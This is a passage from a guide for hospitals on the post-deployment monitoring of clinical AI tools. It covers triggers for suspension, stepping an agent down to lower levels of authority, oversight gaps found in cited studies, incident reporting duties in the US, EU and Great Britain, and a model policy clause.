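Outcomes can also take months to arrive. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the patients a tool is used on and changes in its performance. The first can give an early warning because it doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses. If the patients are suddenly ten years older on average, the hospital can investigate before it has counted any errors.

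### When to act

There are no agreed thresholds for action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists which metrics should trigger action as an open research question. Hospitals should still set provisional triggers before launch, because staff will find it harder to agree on a reason to stop using a tool once they depend on it.

| Trigger | Possible cause | First action |
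|---|---|---|
| Justified overrides rise | The patients, equipment or clinical practice have changed | Recheck the tool's accuracy and restrict its use if it has fallen |
| Unjustified overrides rise | Too many false alarms, or staff who don't know the tool's strengths | Change the alert threshold or retrain users |
| Errors cluster in one patient group | The tool works poorly for that group | Stop using it for that group |
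| Disagreements change after an update | The new version behaves differently | Return to the old version, or suspend the tool if that isn't possible |
| Wrong agreements or wrongly accepted advice increase | Staff have stopped checking | Retrain users and require a first judgement |
| One error that could kill or seriously injure someone if it recurred | A fault in the software or its connections | Suspend the tool until someone explains the error |

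A rise in the share of overrides that reviewers consider justified can be due to chance. If the share goes from 30 in 100 to 45 in 100, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. If it goes from 6 in 20 to 9 in 20, the percentages are the same, but chance would produce such a difference about a third of the time. Testing more patient groups also makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. A statistical signal should therefore prompt reviewers to read the cases. But a hospital shouldn't wait for statistical proof before suspending a tool that has attached results to the wrong patient.

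A fall in disagreements also needs explaining. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined 53,880 scans from the period after the introduction of software for detecting lung clots. Disagreement between radiologists and the software fell sharply over the first two years and then levelled off. The radiologists may have learned from the tool or become too willing to accept its answers, and only checking the cases where they agreed with it could show which.

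Any change to an alert threshold should require approval from clinicians, not just the IT department, because the threshold affects how much disease the tool misses. If the developer has fixed the threshold as part of the authorised device, the hospital has to ask the developer to change it.

If a tool carries out actions, the hospital can reduce its authority without switching it off. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes five levels of authority: giving information, giving advice, preparing an action for a person to confirm, acting within set limits without approval for each case, and managing care adaptively. The paper proposes withholding an action, moving the tool down a level or suspending it when the conditions that made it safe no longer hold. For example, an agent that renews prescriptions by itself could go back to drafting them for a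 doctor to confirm. Each task has its own level, so the same agent could still book appointments.

One named person should be able to suspend a tool at any hour, without waiting for the committee. Staff also need a written plan for working without the tool. Suspending software that sorts urgent scans, for example, could delay care if nobody knows who will sort them instead. Before the tool returns to use, the committee should record what it changed and test whether the change worked.

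### How rarely this happens

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch, though nearly all had involved doctors in developing and testing it. Some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention, so the review doesn't show that oversight stopped everywhere.

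An English hospital trust gives a more detailed picture. Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, looked back at two projects at George Eliot Hospital, one using AI to find fractures and the other to help read prostate scans. The trust had studied disagreements between clinicians and the fracture tool, which revealed that staff weren't sure where to take them. The projects also lacked criteria for stopping or suspending a tool. The team turned these lessons into a checklist and scored how ready each project had been at the start:

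| | Fracture tool | Prostate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Information governance and ethics | 100% | 100% |
| Staff readiness | 60% | 40% |
| Monitoring and stop rules | 40% | 20% |

These scores are only a rough guide, because the team rated its own projects on a checklist it had derived from them. The pattern is still plausible, since hospitals have long had staff and procedures for data protection but may not have made anyone responsible for monitoring an AI tool after launch. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls unclear or poorly implemented responsibilities an "accountability vacuum" and proposes assigning responsibilities across a tool's whole life, including who investigates incidents.

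### Reporting to manufacturers and regulators

A hospital that finds a fault may be one of hundreds using the same software, so it should tell the manufacturer even when no law requires it. The legal duties depend on whether the software is a medical device:

| | Hospitals | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| US | Must report deaths that a device may have contributed to, to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days | Must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred, usually within 30 days |
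| EU | Duties depend on national law | Must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and serious public health threats |
| Great Britain | The MHRA encourages staff to report through its Yellow Card scheme | Must report serious incidents on similar deadlines to the EU's |

Disagreement alone does not make a case reportable when no harm results. For example, if software flags a healthy patient's scan and the radiologist correctly dismisses the flag, the tool's published error rate already covers that kind of mistake.

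A disagreement can reveal a reportable fault even when no patient is harmed. Suppose a nurse rejects a recommended insulin dose because the software has used another patient's blood results. The same fault could kill someone next time. In the US, the hospital may report this malfunction to the FDA but doesn't have to, while the manufacturer probably must report it once it knows. The manufacturer would probably also have to report it in the EU and Great Britain, where serious incidents include those that might have led to death or serious harm. In the EU, manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. Several hospitals' records of harmless errors could together reveal such a rise.

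Staff shouldn't have to work out these rules during a shift. They can report the case internally, and a named safety officer can decide the same day whether it must be reported outside the hospital. If the software falls outside device regulation, as some decision support does in the US, there may be no regulator to report to under these rules. The hospital's contract should then require the vendor to receive and investigate reports. The hospital should also save the output, inputs and software version before the vendor installs a correction, because the error may be impossible to reproduce afterwards.

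### Model clause

A policy could adopt this wording:

> We log every output from AI tools used in high-risk decisions, with the software version and the clinician's response. For each tool, a named group of clinicians and safety staff meets at least monthly. It reviews samples of overrides and of cases in which clinicians accepted the tool's answer over their own. At least quarterly, it also reviews a random sample of cases in which both agreed. Where possible, reviewers decide which answer was right without knowing which came from the tool. Before a tool goes live, we set the triggers for action, including a rise in justified overrides, errors that cluster in one patient group, a change after an update, and any error that could cause death or serious injury if it recurred. The group may retrain users, ask for a different alert threshold, restrict the tool or suspend it, and it tells staff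 what it has changed. A named person may suspend a tool at any time, and we keep a written plan for working without it. We do not allow a tool to retrain itself on our clinicians' decisions without testing and approval of the new version. Staff report any suspected fault that could have caused serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. The safety officer informs the manufacturer, decides the same day whether the law requires a report to a regulator, and preserves the evidence.
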